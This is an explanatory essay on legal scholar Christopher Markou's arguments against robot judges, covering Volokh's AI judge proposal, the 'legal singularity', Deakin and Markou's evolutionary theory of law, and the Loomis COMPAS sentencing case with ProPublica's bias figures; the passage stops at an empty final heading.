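# Christopher Markou on robot judges and automating legal judgment

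## The case for robot judges and Markou's part in the debate

Christopher Markou is a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham who has argued since 2017 against handing the work of judges to artificial intelligence. Markou wrote some of these arguments with Simon Deakin, a law professor at Cambridge. Their opponents think software could settle legal questions faster and more cheaply than courts do, with fewer errors and less prejudice. The two sides disagree about what software can do and about what a judgment is. Software that reliably produced correct answers would be enough if a judgment were simply a correct answer, but it may not be if a judgment's force depends on how a court reached it.

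### Kinds of automated judging

Courts can automate judgment to different degrees. Software may only advise, by finding cases, drafting text or estimating risk, while a human judge decides. American courts already use programs that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Software may also produce the decision, with a person checking it before or after it takes effect. A robot judge, or AI judge, decides the dispute alone. The boundaries between these uses can blur, since a judge who signs every draft the software offers is deciding very little.

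The most famous robot judge, an Estonian system for small claims, never existed. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing it, and legal scholars repeated the story. Crootof (2019) opened *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* by presenting it as fact. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading and denied that the country's public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition". The ministry did plan to automate orders for payment, a simple procedure for creditors that accounts for about half of all civil cases.

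The Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026) describes how that procedure works now. For money claims of up to €8,000, algorithms prepare a payment order from the information the parties supply, and the order can be enforced like a judgment. People still oversee matters such as jurisdiction and the proper delivery of documents. This is closer to software deciding under human review than to a robot judge, and the software has little to weigh. Estonia's chief justice, Villu Kõve, was more open to the idea than the ministry's denial might suggest. In February 2020, Kõve would not rule out that AI could handle some standard matters from start to finish, with people stepping in only for disputes or appeals.

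Most of the larger proposals rely on machine learning. Programmers take a large set of past examples and let a procedure adjust the program's numerical settings until its outputs fit them, instead of writing rules by hand. Trained on old tax cases and their results, such a program can estimate how a court would decide a new one. Judges also use past cases. Under the doctrine of precedent, a judge follows what earlier courts decided in similar cases, unless the new case differs in a way that matters. A party who loses may appeal to a higher court, which looks for mistakes. Its ruling may change the rule for later cases as well as the result in this one. Much of Markou's argument depends on how closely these two ways of learning from old cases resemble each other.

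### Tegmark, Posner and Volokh

In a passage of *Life 3.0* (2017) quoted in Deakin and Markou's *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (2020), the physicist Max Tegmark describes the appeal of robot judges. He says a legal process can be viewed abstractly as a computation that takes in evidence and laws and produces a decision. A "robojudge" would carry out that computation without tiring and without bias, would know the latest law, and would hold every case to the same standard. Tegmark ascribes this dream to "some scholars", and in the quoted passage he only reports it. The dream does address a real complaint, which is that human judges sometimes reach different results for people in the same legal position for reasons nobody would defend, such as fatigue or an overlooked statute.

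Deakin and Markou also count Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, as cautious but sympathetic. In *How Judges Think* (2008), Posner wrote that if judges did nothing more than apply clear rules to facts found without bias, they would be well on the way to being replaced by AI programs. Posner then wondered why "originalists and other legalists are not AI enthusiasts". Legalists hold that judges should only apply the law as they find it. "Sympathetic" seems the wrong word, because Posner's "if" suggests that judges plainly do more than apply rules. Read that way, the remark challenges the legalists' theory of judging, and Markou could use it too.

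Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, makes the fullest argument for the robot judge itself. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) imagines a program that could converse like a person and then argue like a lawyer. He argues that we should evaluate it by its output, regardless of its method or whether it really thinks, as we would a program that diagnosed diseases reliably. If it regularly writes opinions that we regard as sound, we should accept it as a judge. It would have to give written reasons for its verdicts, which Volokh expects an AI judge to need even more than a human judge does.

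Volokh describes a test for whether a program is good enough. The program and, for example, ten average performers in the field do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which came from the computer. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It does not have to match the best judge, just as a self-driving car does not have to match the best driver. The comparison group must suit the job, so a candidate for the Supreme Court would be compared with experienced appellate judges. Such a program would probably also be cheaper, quicker and free of certain biases, so Volokh thinks it could make courts fairer and easier for poor and middle-class litigants to use.

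The panel would grade legal opinions by how persuasive they are, though Volokh treats fact-finding separately. Volokh uses the same test to get from an AI advocate to an AI judge. A program that can write a winning brief can write the best available argument for each possible outcome. If another component then compares those arguments and picks the most persuasive, the program has both a decision and the reasons for it. Volokh admits that this is likely the most controversial claim in the essay. It assumes that a panel persuaded by an opinion has concluded that the result is correct, but clever advocates often persuade people of wrong results. Volokh's position is still stronger than that objection suggests, because lawyers have no answer key for human opinions either and assess them in much the same way.

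Volokh wants courts to introduce such a judge gradually. Software would start with court interpreting, move on to writing briefs and then draft opinions for human judges to review. If the judges kept adopting the drafts, Volokh thinks it would make sense to let the program decide cases, and eventually perhaps to let it develop the law at the appellate level. Volokh's worries are mainly practical, above all that somebody might hack the program or exploit a glitch in it. The change would also probably require constitutional amendments. The proposal assumes software that can win the contest Volokh described, which was a big assumption in 2019. Alschner (2023) points out in *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?* that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had passed the US bar exam by 2023. Passing an exam is not the same as winning that contest, but the assumption no longer looks far-fetched.

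### The legal singularity

Benjamin Alarie, a tax scholar at the University of Toronto, expects a larger change than a new kind of judge. Alarie coined the term "legal singularity" in April 2016, a year after co-founding Blue J, a company that sells AI research software for tax law. In the University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*, Alarie recalls combining the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s view that law is a matter of predicting what courts will do with the observation that machine learning is a prediction technology that keeps getting better. In the 2016 article, Alarie expected more data and better inference to lead to the singularity over the course of the century. Alarie did not assume a machine with general, human-like intelligence, but foresaw a legal system "beyond the complete understanding of any person", a phrase that Deakin and Markou single out.

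Alarie and Abdi Aidid, a Toronto colleague who had also worked at Blue J, set out the idea in full in *The Legal Singularity* (2023). Their central term is functional completeness, which they define as a condition in which "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution". Aidid's shorter version, in EY's *Revolutionizing law with AI* (2024), is "the practical elimination of legal uncertainty". The book's contents page from University of Toronto Press lists a passage headed "Complete, as in No Gaps – Not Complete, as in Done", and Alarie has described the singularity as a continuing process of improvement.

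Speed limits are one of the book's examples. Today's limit is one number on a sign, but a more fully specified law could change the number with the traffic, or set a different one for each driver according to experience. No human could memorise a legal code that detailed, but nobody would need to, because software would tell each driver the rule that applied at that moment. The law would become far more complicated but much easier to follow. Some critics see this as a programmers' fantasy. *All Rise For Judge AI* (2024), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, blamed "computer nerds" who would not recognise a correct legal answer, which is unfair to Aidid and Alarie, who are both law professors. The post also raised the better question of who would hear an appeal from a court of AI.

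Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, breaks the book's argument into four steps:

1. Uncertainty is the fault in present law. Powerful parties exploit it, ordinary people cannot afford the advice that would dispel it, and results come to depend on wealth more than on merit.
2. Removing uncertainty would therefore be good. People who can know the law in advance are harder to push around, so a predictable order would restrain arbitrary power as well as save time.
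3. Prediction proves that it can be done. Aidid and Alarie offer their own models of one doctrine in US federal tax law, with accuracies above ninety per cent.
4. The critics have answers coming. Aidid and Alarie sort them into those who think that computation misses some essence of legal reasoning and those who think that it threatens the rule of law, and reply to each group.

Markou accepts much of the first step in the argument, that legal systems are slow and expensive, that access to them is uneven, and that this most harms the people least able to bear it. He objects to calling uncertainty a defect before asking what it does. Deakin and Markou hold that legal categories adapt to a changing society because their meaning is partly open, so a law with no uncertainty left could no longer adapt. Aidid and Alarie can reply that their complete law would keep changing too. Both sides want law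 that can change, but they disagree about whether it can do so without people arguing over what it means.

Alschner, who calls the book's case compelling, also questions the third step, noting that machine learning yields probabilities. A program that classifies a worker correctly in four cases out of five gives an informed guess, like a good lawyer's, whereas a fully specified law would offer certainty. Rules written directly as computer code come closer to certainty, and Alschner is surprised that Aidid and Alarie give them so little attention.

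Aidid and Alarie do not call for replacing judges. Alarie says that the technology would give judges "more information to better exercise their discretion", and Markou acknowledges that this is their position. But Alschner reports a passage in which they speculate that a network of humans, humans with AI and pure AI systems might one day make millions of decisions and replace today's judiciary. The publisher's page for *Superjustice* (2026), Alarie's next book, written with Samuel Becher, advertises a blueprint for "hybrid human and AI justice". That book was due out in July 2026, a month after Markou's paper, so the paper's criticisms address Aidid and Alarie's 2023 book.

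Markou's criticism therefore extends beyond robot judges to a legal order in which human judges remain but software settles beforehand which facts count and which outcome is normal. Markou calls this "engineered autopoiesis". Autopoiesis is the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's term for a system that produces its own elements out of earlier ones, as law makes new judgments out of old ones. In the engineered version, the legal vocabulary survives, but computational control produces the decisions. This argument against continuous automatic steering applies less directly to Volokh's AI judge, which would read briefs and publish reasons, and could work within a court system much like the present one.

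### Markou's writings from 2017 to 2026

The earliest text is a short article that Markou wrote alone, as a doctoral student at Cambridge, for the website The Conversation. The magazine *Discover* republished it as *Are We Ready for Robot Judges?* (2017). Despite its title, the article is mostly about software that advises, in particular Compas, a commercial program whose risk score a court had considered when sentencing a Wisconsin man, Eric Loomis. Markou (2017) objected mainly to secrecy, because legal systems depend on transparency and the possibility of review. He wrote that an open-source version that outsiders could inspect "would be an improvement". He ended by advising scepticism until someone could say where and why courts were using AI, and under what oversight.

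In 2020 Deakin and Markou edited a collection, *Is Law Computable?*, and their joint introduction moved the argument away from secrecy. They wrote that AI judges presuppose a view of law in which judgments are outputs computed from fixed rules "in a societal vacuum". Publishing the code would not change that assumption. Another joint chapter, *Ex Machina Lex*, drew on Luhmann to argue that courts shape legal categories as they apply them, so there is no independent set of right answers to test a program against.

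By 2022 Deakin and Markou had also compared legal reasoning with machine learning. Backpropagation corrects a model by working backwards from its errors, and they see something like it in appeals and repeated litigation. They contrast it with what they call forward-propagation, in which lawyers stretch the language of old cases to cover new facts and sometimes change the rule by doing so. They hold that machine learning can model only the error correction.

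Markou wrote the June 2026 working paper alone, though Deakin commented on a draft. It extends their joint argument from how lawyers reason to how a legal order sustains itself, and adds the idea of structured friction, by which he means the time, the giving of reasons, the openness to interpretation and the chances of revision that legal procedure contains. Markou regards these as part of what makes something law, whereas Aidid and Alarie see them as delay and expense. He does not reject computers in court, but proposes safeguards, including a "right to a second system", so that nobody's appeal consists of running the same model again. His position is still much more demanding than that of the 2017 article, because he would now object even to a predictive system that was transparent and perfectly calibrated.

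## Whether predicting decisions amounts to judging

Alarie took up Holmes's view of law as prediction. Deakin and Markou recall that Holmes, in his 1897 article, looked at law through the eyes of a "bad man", someone without ethics who wants only to avoid paying damages and stay out of jail. The bad man needs a forecast, and so does a client choosing between a settlement and a trial. A judge cannot use one in the same way, because the decision to be forecast is the judge's own. Legal philosophers have long made this objection to Holmes. It leaves open whether software that forecasts court decisions very well has also learned to do what courts do, and Markou and Deakin answer that it has learned only part of it.

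### Law as an evolving system

Markou and Deakin's *Ex Machina Lex* (2019), later a chapter in their 2020 collection, treats law as something that evolves. They accept that many aspects of legal reasoning have "algorithmic features" and could lend themselves to automation. Their *Evolutionary Interpretation* (2022) compares the two kinds of learning more closely. It describes evolution as "direct fitting", a repeated, mindless process in which a system and its surroundings shape each other until they match. Natural selection is the main example, and they think law is another.

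In law, variation comes from the disputes people bring to court, because no two have quite the same facts. Judges select by accepting some arguments and rejecting others, and appeal courts select again among the rulings. What survives is retained as precedent, which later courts can narrow, extend or distinguish.

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current machine learning, goes through a comparable cycle in training. After each wrong answer, backpropagation calculates how much each of the program's settings contributed to the error. The training procedure then adjusts every setting slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Appeals and repeated litigation correct the law in a similar way, because a bad rule keeps producing disputes until the courts limit it or drop it. Deakin and Markou call machine learning "a version of the same process" and think it could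 help scholars understand how law changes over the long run.

They disagree with the predictors about individual cases, where they think a judge depends on forward-propagation, the stretching of old legal language to new facts. (Engineers use the same term for passing inputs through a network to get an output.) In 2022 they wrote that machine learning was "unlikely" to capture this kind of reasoning well.

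The argument also draws on Luhmann's theory of autopoiesis, in which law consists of communications such as claims, contracts, statutes and judgments, and each counts as legal because it connects to earlier ones. Law sorts events by a single distinction, legal or illegal, which is too abstract to decide a case. Courts therefore need what Luhmann calls programmes, such as doctrines and rules of evidence, and they revise these as they apply them. Outside events can influence law only once somebody has put them into legal terms. For example, a dispute between a driver and a company has to become a claim for unpaid wages before a court can act on it.

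A program that predicts legal decisions has no outside "ground truth", the engineers' term for the correct answers to a set of examples. A program that looks for cancer in skin photographs has one, because a laboratory can examine the tissue. For legal disputes, the correct answers are whatever courts have said, and courts can change those answers by revising their own categories.

### A driver and a classifier

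Markou and Deakin illustrate this with the classification of work relationships. Employees generally have legal protections that the self-employed lack. Markou and Deakin argue that the rules for distinguishing the two groups are incomplete at the point where they are applied to the "chaotic" data that the rest of society produces.

English judges have made a similar observation without any theory of evolution. *Is Legal Knowledge Regressing (Thanks to AI)?* (Samuel, 2023), a review of the 2020 collection, quotes Mummery J in *Hall v Lorimer*, a 1992 case on whether somebody was in business on their own account. The judge said that the court had to build up a picture from the details and then stand back from it, rather than run through a checklist. He added that a detail that mattered in one situation might matter less in another.

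This example is an added illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a programmer fits a simple classifier to thousands of employment cases from before the smartphone. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. A total above zero means "worker" and a total below zero means "self-employed". Owning the main equipment counts −2, choosing one's own hours −2, a contract that says "self-employed" −1, and a price set by the firm +1. A driver for a ride-hailing app then brings a claim. The driver owns the car, chooses the hours and has signed a contract that denies any employment, while the company sets the fare. The total is −4, well below zero, so the program classifies the driver as self-employed. Passengers also rate the driver, and the app logs out drivers who turn down too many trips. Neither fact affects the total, because neither appeared in the old cases.

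In *Uber v Aslam* (2021) the UK Supreme Court held that drivers in roughly this position were workers, a British category between employee and self-employed that carries rights to the minimum wage and paid leave. The court refused to start from the written contract, because the legislation existed to protect people who could not bargain over such contracts. It treated the ratings and the penalties for declining trips as ways of controlling the drivers. In a classifier's terms, the contract lost most of its weight and the ratings began to count, though the category was still called "worker". Deakin and Markou quote a 1924 passage in which John Dewey anticipated this problem, writing that law gives less certainty where "new devices in business and communication bring about new forms of human relationship".

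The example is less one-sided than it looks. The drivers had already won at all three lower levels, so there were good grounds for a person or a program to predict the result. The legal novelty is also open to doubt. In Oxford Law Faculty's *The algorithmic boss*, the employment lawyer Jeremias Adams-Prassl says that employers have long tried to pass their staff off as self-employed, and that only the technology of control was new. A better classifier would have had a feature called "control", and it might have answered correctly if the star ratings had been entered under that feature. But whoever entered them as a form of control would have done the most important legal reasoning in the case before the program ran.

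Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has put such choices into software. Myer's *Get on the Scene Like a Tax Machine* describes HMRC's online test of employment status, which asks multiple-choice questions and returns a classification. Critics objected that the test left out "mutuality of obligation", roughly whether one side must offer work and the other must accept it, though Myer notes that this factor may have limited relevance. HMRC promises to stand by the result if the user's information is correct and the arrangement is not contrived, so for a taxpayer who relies on that promise, the test does more than predict HMRC's view.

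### What an accuracy figure measures

Aidid and Alarie's best evidence is their accuracy of above ninety per cent in predicting outcomes under the economic substance doctrine, which lets US courts deny tax benefits to a transaction that has no real purpose or effect apart from saving tax. According to Markou, the models made these predictions from data on past judicial outcomes. A taxpayer who learns that a scheme will almost certainly fail in court can avoid years of litigation, and clients would value a tax adviser who was right nine times in ten.

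The accuracy figure shows little about judging without the base rate. If the government won 85 of every 100 such cases, a program that always answered "government" would score 85 per cent. The source of the facts matters too. Masha Medvedeva, then at the University of Groningen, wrote a reply published with Deakin and Markou's 2022 paper, and her work with McBride concerns this weakness in prediction research. Drawing on that work, Internet Policy Review's *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?* criticises a well-known collection of Indian judgments because it includes facts that were available only after the decision, so a model trained on them is not forecasting. The problem could affect any system that takes its facts from published judgments, since a judge who has reached a conclusion tends to describe the facts that support it. This criticism concerns how people test prediction,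 and better data could resolve it. It does not directly support Deakin and Markou's view that prediction leaves out something a judge does.

Better data would not supply an external ground truth. A court that departs from the forecast may have made a mistake or changed the law, and the accuracy score counts both as misses. Accuracy is also measured by agreement with courts, so it could no longer be measured if the program decided all the cases itself. High accuracy therefore cannot qualify a program to be the only judge. The program might still judge well, and Volokh's panel of graders would be one way to find out.

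Markou relies on another difference, identified by Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford. When a high court overrules a precedent, one decision changes the law for every similar case. In machine learning, Binns writes, "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". If the programmer of the invented classifier adds the driver's case to ten thousand older ones and refits the weights, they will hardly change, and the next driver will still score close to −4. A trial court would have to follow the new ruling immediately. Programmers can correct for this manually, for instance by deleting the overruled cases or making the new one count far more. To do so, they must decide which old cases the ruling affects, which is often the question the lawyers are disputing.

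### Language models and new precedents

Binns's point applies much less well to a language model, because it can be given a new case without being retrained. A user can give it the whole judgment in *Uber v Aslam*, add the facts of a dispute about food couriers and ask how the ruling applies. The model can generate an argument that the reasoning extends to couriers, or that a courier's freedom to send a substitute distinguishes the case. Somebody still has to make sure that it has the right precedent and does not use older law from its training data instead. But the task looks very much like what Deakin and Markou meant by forward-propagation.

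Their doubt dates from an earlier period. The 2022 paper was already on the programme of *Philosophers seminar 2020* (2020), organised by COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, and the systems they had in mind learned from large sets of past examples. *Ex Machina Lex* cited psychologists' finding that seven-month-old infants pick up rules of language from a few examples in under two minutes. Such quick learning no longer separates people from machines so clearly.

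The work of Giovanni Sartor, an Italian specialist in AI and law, shows how far the field has moved. In 1998 Sartor and Karl Branting wrote, in a passage Deakin and Markou quote with approval, that no simple pattern-matching algorithm could accurately model judicial decisions. They explained that courts have to find acceptable solutions in exactly those cases where the facts, the rules or the fit between them are controversial. Janeček and Sartor's *Legal interpretation and AI* (2026) describes research in which language models generate interpretive suggestions and arguments themselves, whereas older expert systems only stored interpretations that people had already worked out.

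In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes trial that an earlier study had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported or opposed the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but failed.

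GPT-4o followed the precedent more faithfully than the judges did, which counts against the view that machines cannot take in a precedent. The result is weaker evidence about forward-propagation, which includes seeing when an old case should not govern a new one. The judges did not show that skill either, unless their sympathy reflected some legal consideration that the experimenters had not counted. The experiment also covered only one simulated case, and GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. A closer test would train a model only on material from before a landmark ruling and ask it to decide the case. If the model disagreed with the court, someone would still have to judge which of them was right.

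Deakin and Markou's own theory gives them a further reason for caution. If law evolves by a blind process, the source of the variation should not matter much. An argument written by a program could, like any other, persuade a court, survive an appeal and enter the law, or it could fail.

Markou seems to have seen the danger. The 2026 paper repeats the old doubt more strongly, replacing the 2022 claim that machine learning was "unlikely" to do something well with the claim that it "cannot" do it. But the paper's conclusion no longer depends on this claim. Markou calls the reply that computers will do tomorrow what they cannot do today "probably right in some form", and says that the argument does not depend on denying it. The remaining objection is to a change in how law reproduces itself, however capable the machines become.

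### The quarrel over "essence"

Under the heading "Law's Unquantifiable Essence", Aidid and Alarie reply to Deakin and Markou and to the legal scholars Frank Pasquale, Mireille Hildebrandt and Jennifer Cobbe. As Markou reports it, they first accuse these critics of defending complexity for its own sake, which suits the lawyers who are paid to decipher it. They say that Deakin and Markou's description of legal reasoning as experimentation shows indifference to the people whose liberty or property is at stake. They then cite studies of US federal cases about misclassified workers, the kind of dispute Deakin and Markou chose as their example, and argue that the existing way of deciding these cases produces predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. Finally, they say that computational law relies on established rules and facts, as traditional legal reasoning does.

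Markou replies that he and Deakin never claimed that judging has an essence. Their claim was about how a court connects rules to facts and how the rules change as it does so. Two systems could share every building block and still differ in how they do this. The driver's case supports the claim. The parties disagreed about which rule governed and which facts mattered, so an appeal to established rules and facts would have assumed the answer. But few cases are like that one. Once the Supreme Court had ruled, many later claims by drivers needed little more than a settled rule and some records from the app, and for those Aidid and Alarie's reply seems right.

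Markou's account also simplifies the earlier work. His old research profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, CSaP's *Dr Christopher Markou*, suggests that social facts and legal concepts might have "some irreducible quality" that computation cannot capture, or cannot capture completely. In 2020 Deakin and Markou argued that replicating the logic of legal reasoning might not be enough, drawing on a passage from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that social meaning depends on the situation and that observation alone cannot reveal it. *Ex Machina Lex* ends, as Samuel quotes it, with the claim that legal forms "cannot be completely captured by mathematical algorithms". Samuel, who is critical of robot judges, calls this a weak conclusion that begs the question.

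Each of these passages says that law contains something computation cannot fully represent, and a reader could fairly call that an essence. The profile's wording is tentative, and it was introducing a research question. Deakin and Markou had also made the same charge themselves, accusing the LegalTech industry of assuming a "purified essence" of law that mathematics could extract. Aidid and Alarie did not invent the argument about essence, but they overlooked the argument about operations, which is better and was already present in 2020.

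If the argument about essence were sound, it would prove more about robot judges than the argument about operations does. Luhmann's theory concerns communications and the links between them, and that basic idea does not require a human author. Markou likewise defines a jurist by function, as an actor who keeps law open through argument, justification and challenge. A classifier that returns a score does not do this. A program might qualify if other courts cited, criticised and sometimes overruled its written opinions, unless a judgment also needs something from the person who gives it.

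## What gives a judgment its authority

Even a program that reasoned well would need some right to make decisions about people who never agreed to obey it. Markou came to this problem through the case of Eric Loomis, who was sentenced to prison in Wisconsin. In *Why using AI to sentence criminals is a dangerous idea* (2017), a short article for The Conversation, he objected to the role of a secret risk score in that sentence.

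### The Loomis case

As Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) recounts in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the judge could still consider them. Loomis's file included a report from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to give separate scores, from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and committing another violent crime.

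Loomis scored high on all three. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Markou mistakenly wrote that the Wisconsin Supreme Court "convicted" Loomis. Loomis was convicted on his guilty plea. The Supreme Court decided only whether he should have a new sentencing hearing, and in July 2016 it refused one without dissent. Markou also attributed to that court the trial judge's statement that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. The judge said this after Loomis challenged the sentence, and the Supreme Court accepted it.

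Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process because he could not check its secret formula for accuracy, the score described groups and not him, and it took gender into account. Bradley answered that judges may consider COMPAS scores within limits. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison somebody or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

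Any report containing a score must now warn the judge about the following:

- Northpointe keeps the weighting of the factors secret.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have asked whether the program rates minority offenders as high risk too often.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
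- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These limits are less clear than they look. The court also allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to tell apart from deciding whether to imprison them. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also complained that the justices did not understand COMPAS yet had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

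Bradley allowed the scores because they at least draw on recorded outcomes. Many decisions in criminal justice, such as how long supervision should last, had often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice.

### Secrecy and biased errors

In 2017 Markou called the use of such secret software the "black boxing" of the legal system and joked that the report might include measurements of Loomis's skull, but the secrecy was narrower than his joke suggested. Loomis had a copy of the report, which listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve arrests, and he could correct any wrong answers. He could not find out how the program weighted the answers, so he could not argue that a particular weight was unreasonable.

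Markou also worried that the program could influence the judge. He asked how anyone could know that the sentence would have been the same without it, given the biases that may arise when a seemingly all-powerful system suggests what to do. AI systems, he warned, can also inherit the racial and gender biases of their creators. He preferred an open COMPAS to a secret one, and he conceded that the Wisconsin court had done nothing illegal and that technology had improved courts before.

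As evidence of bias, Markou cited the news organisation ProPublica, which had compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants and counts both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The overall rearrest rates in the first row were calculated from its published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
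|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The program's mistakes therefore tended to hurt black defendants and favour white ones. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, by then branded Equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias, arguing that the test was fair because it was equally predictive for both groups. The last row of the table roughly supports the claim of equal predictiveness, since a higher-risk label meant nearly the same thing for both groups.

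Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people labelled higher risk in each group are later rearrested. In the group with the higher rearrest rate, the program has to label a larger share of people higher risk to catch the same share of those who are later rearrested. Forty per cent of those labels are still wrong, and a smaller share of that group avoids rearrest, so a larger share of the people who avoid it get the wrong label. As long as rearrest rates differ, no imperfect score can equalise all three of the lower rows.

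*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error lowers the first and last rows of the table but hardly changes the two middle ones, so the finding about unequal errors still holds. Publishing the formula would not have removed the inequality. Somebody would still have had to choose which kind of equality the program should aim for, and to justify that choice to the people it harmed.

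### Power, obedience and contest

Deakin and Markou gave a more general account of authority in 2020. A legal decision is an exercise of power, and they follow the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu in treating that power as symbolic as well as material. A conviction, for example, can send someone to prison and also changes how other people regard them. They hold that such power is legitimate only if courts exercise it through a process that meets society's procedural expectations, which they call "highly contingent and socially constructed".

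That description weakens the argument against robot judges, because contingent expectations can change. If a generation grew up with software deciding small claims, the software might meet the condition.

Deakin and Markou also draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that a rule's legal validity does not settle whether anyone should obey it. In his view, people must still subject the law's demands to moral scrutiny, whatever authority the official system has. Deakin and Markou fear that AI judges would make this scrutiny ineffective, particularly where the algorithm is technically opaque or a trade secret. They consider objecting to AI judges before courts adopt them to be part of the same scrutiny.

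Hart's point applies to every court, however, including those with human judges. A citizen could conclude that a robot judge's ruling was wicked and refuse to comply. Hart's point does help against the narrower claim that accuracy is all a judge needs, because a program could apply an unjust law with perfect accuracy and citizens would still have to decide whether to obey.

The third part of the argument comes from Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who has also worked on computer science. In the passage that Deakin and Markou quote, she accepts that machines may become very good at simulating legal judgment but says we should not mistake the simulation for the real thing. Real judgment depends on "the contestability of any specific interpretation". On this view, a ruling is a step in an argument that the losing side can continue, and a program that only reproduces the likely result has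 not made a ruling in this sense.

A defender of robot judges can accept this and make the procedure open to challenge. The law could let the parties argue before the program decides, require the program to publish reasons, and allow an appeal to human judges. Volokh's AI judge would already have to give written reasons. Hildebrandt's distinction therefore rules out treating a bare score as a judgment, but it does not obviously rule out a robot judge whose decisions people can challenge.

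### From secrecy to reasons

Markou's case once rested on secrecy, but by 2026 he objects that even an accurate and transparent score gives judges "a substitute currency of legitimacy". Judges ordinarily defend a sentence by referring to the law, the facts and proportionality. Once a validated score is in the file, they can also defend the sentence by saying that it agrees with a statistical baseline.

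The score does not have to bind anyone to have this effect. A judge who wants to give probation to someone with a high score now has to explain departing from it, while a judge who chooses prison can cite the score if colleagues or an appeal court ask questions. Even a level-headed judge would know which decisions were easier to defend. Markou says explicitly that this is not a claim about cognitive bias, which had been his worry in 2017.

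Agreement with a baseline is sometimes an acceptable reason. Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, and many American judges already refer to sentencing guidelines. But guidelines are public rules about punishment, and lawyers can argue about what they mean, whereas a risk score predicts what people with similar records will do. Bradley's opinion quotes scholars who say that such predictions have no role in a sentence based solely on blame.

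Markou expects Aidid and Alarie to reply that the problem lies in today's primitive tools, and that better ones would supply genuine inputs to legal reasoning. He grants this but holds that even a perfect tool would change how judges justify their decisions. He doesn't measure this change, for example by comparing the reasons judges give with and without scores. In Loomis's case, the appeal court resisted the change by insisting that other factors support the sentence. Markou takes this as evidence that the duty to give reasons slows the change. That is plausible, but the ruling also suggests that courts can use scores without accepting them as a justification.

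Markou proposes a rule that an automated output may prompt a judge to give reasons but may never replace them. In sentencing, the judge would have to explain why an automated score was legally relevant, how it weighed against other considerations, and which alternative descriptions of the case the judge had rejected.

When sentencing Loomis, for example, the judge would first have to say what the score was relevant to. The score could bear on whether supervision in the community would protect the public, but not on how much punishment Loomis deserved.

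Weighing the score would be harder. The judge had cited Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk tools as if they were separate considerations. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, and Loomis's report recorded four new charges or arrests during probation and at least five returns to custody during parole. The score therefore partly repeated the other findings that the judge later said it had reinforced. A judge who had to explain how he weighed the score would have had to notice this double counting.

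Loomis gave a competing description of the case, saying he had driven the car only after the shooting. The judge rejected it because the prosecution's version fitted the facts better. COMPAS could contribute nothing to that finding, which may well have affected the sentence more than its risk score did.

Markou's rule is close to what Abrahamson wanted and stricter than what the majority required. Under the majority's approach, a judge can mention a score without explaining further, as long as the judge lists enough other factors. The court accepted the trial judge's assurance that the score made no difference. But the judge had no need to cite a score that made no difference, and if it did make one, Loomis was owed an explanation of how.

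The obvious weakness of any such rule is that judges' stated reasons may not be their real ones. A judge could choose prison because of the score, then write a sound explanation that doesn't rely on it. The usual defence is that published reasons are useful whatever the judge was really thinking, because an appeal court can test them and later litigants can hold the courts to them. In Wisconsin, failing to explain the reasoning behind a sentence is itself an error.

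This defence creates a problem for Markou. If reasons count because others can test and use them, then reasons written by a program could count too, as Volokh argues. The rule excludes a robot judge that issues scores, but not one that writes opinions and answers objections, unless Markou can show that the person giving the reasons contributes something beyond the published text.

### Where the discretion goes

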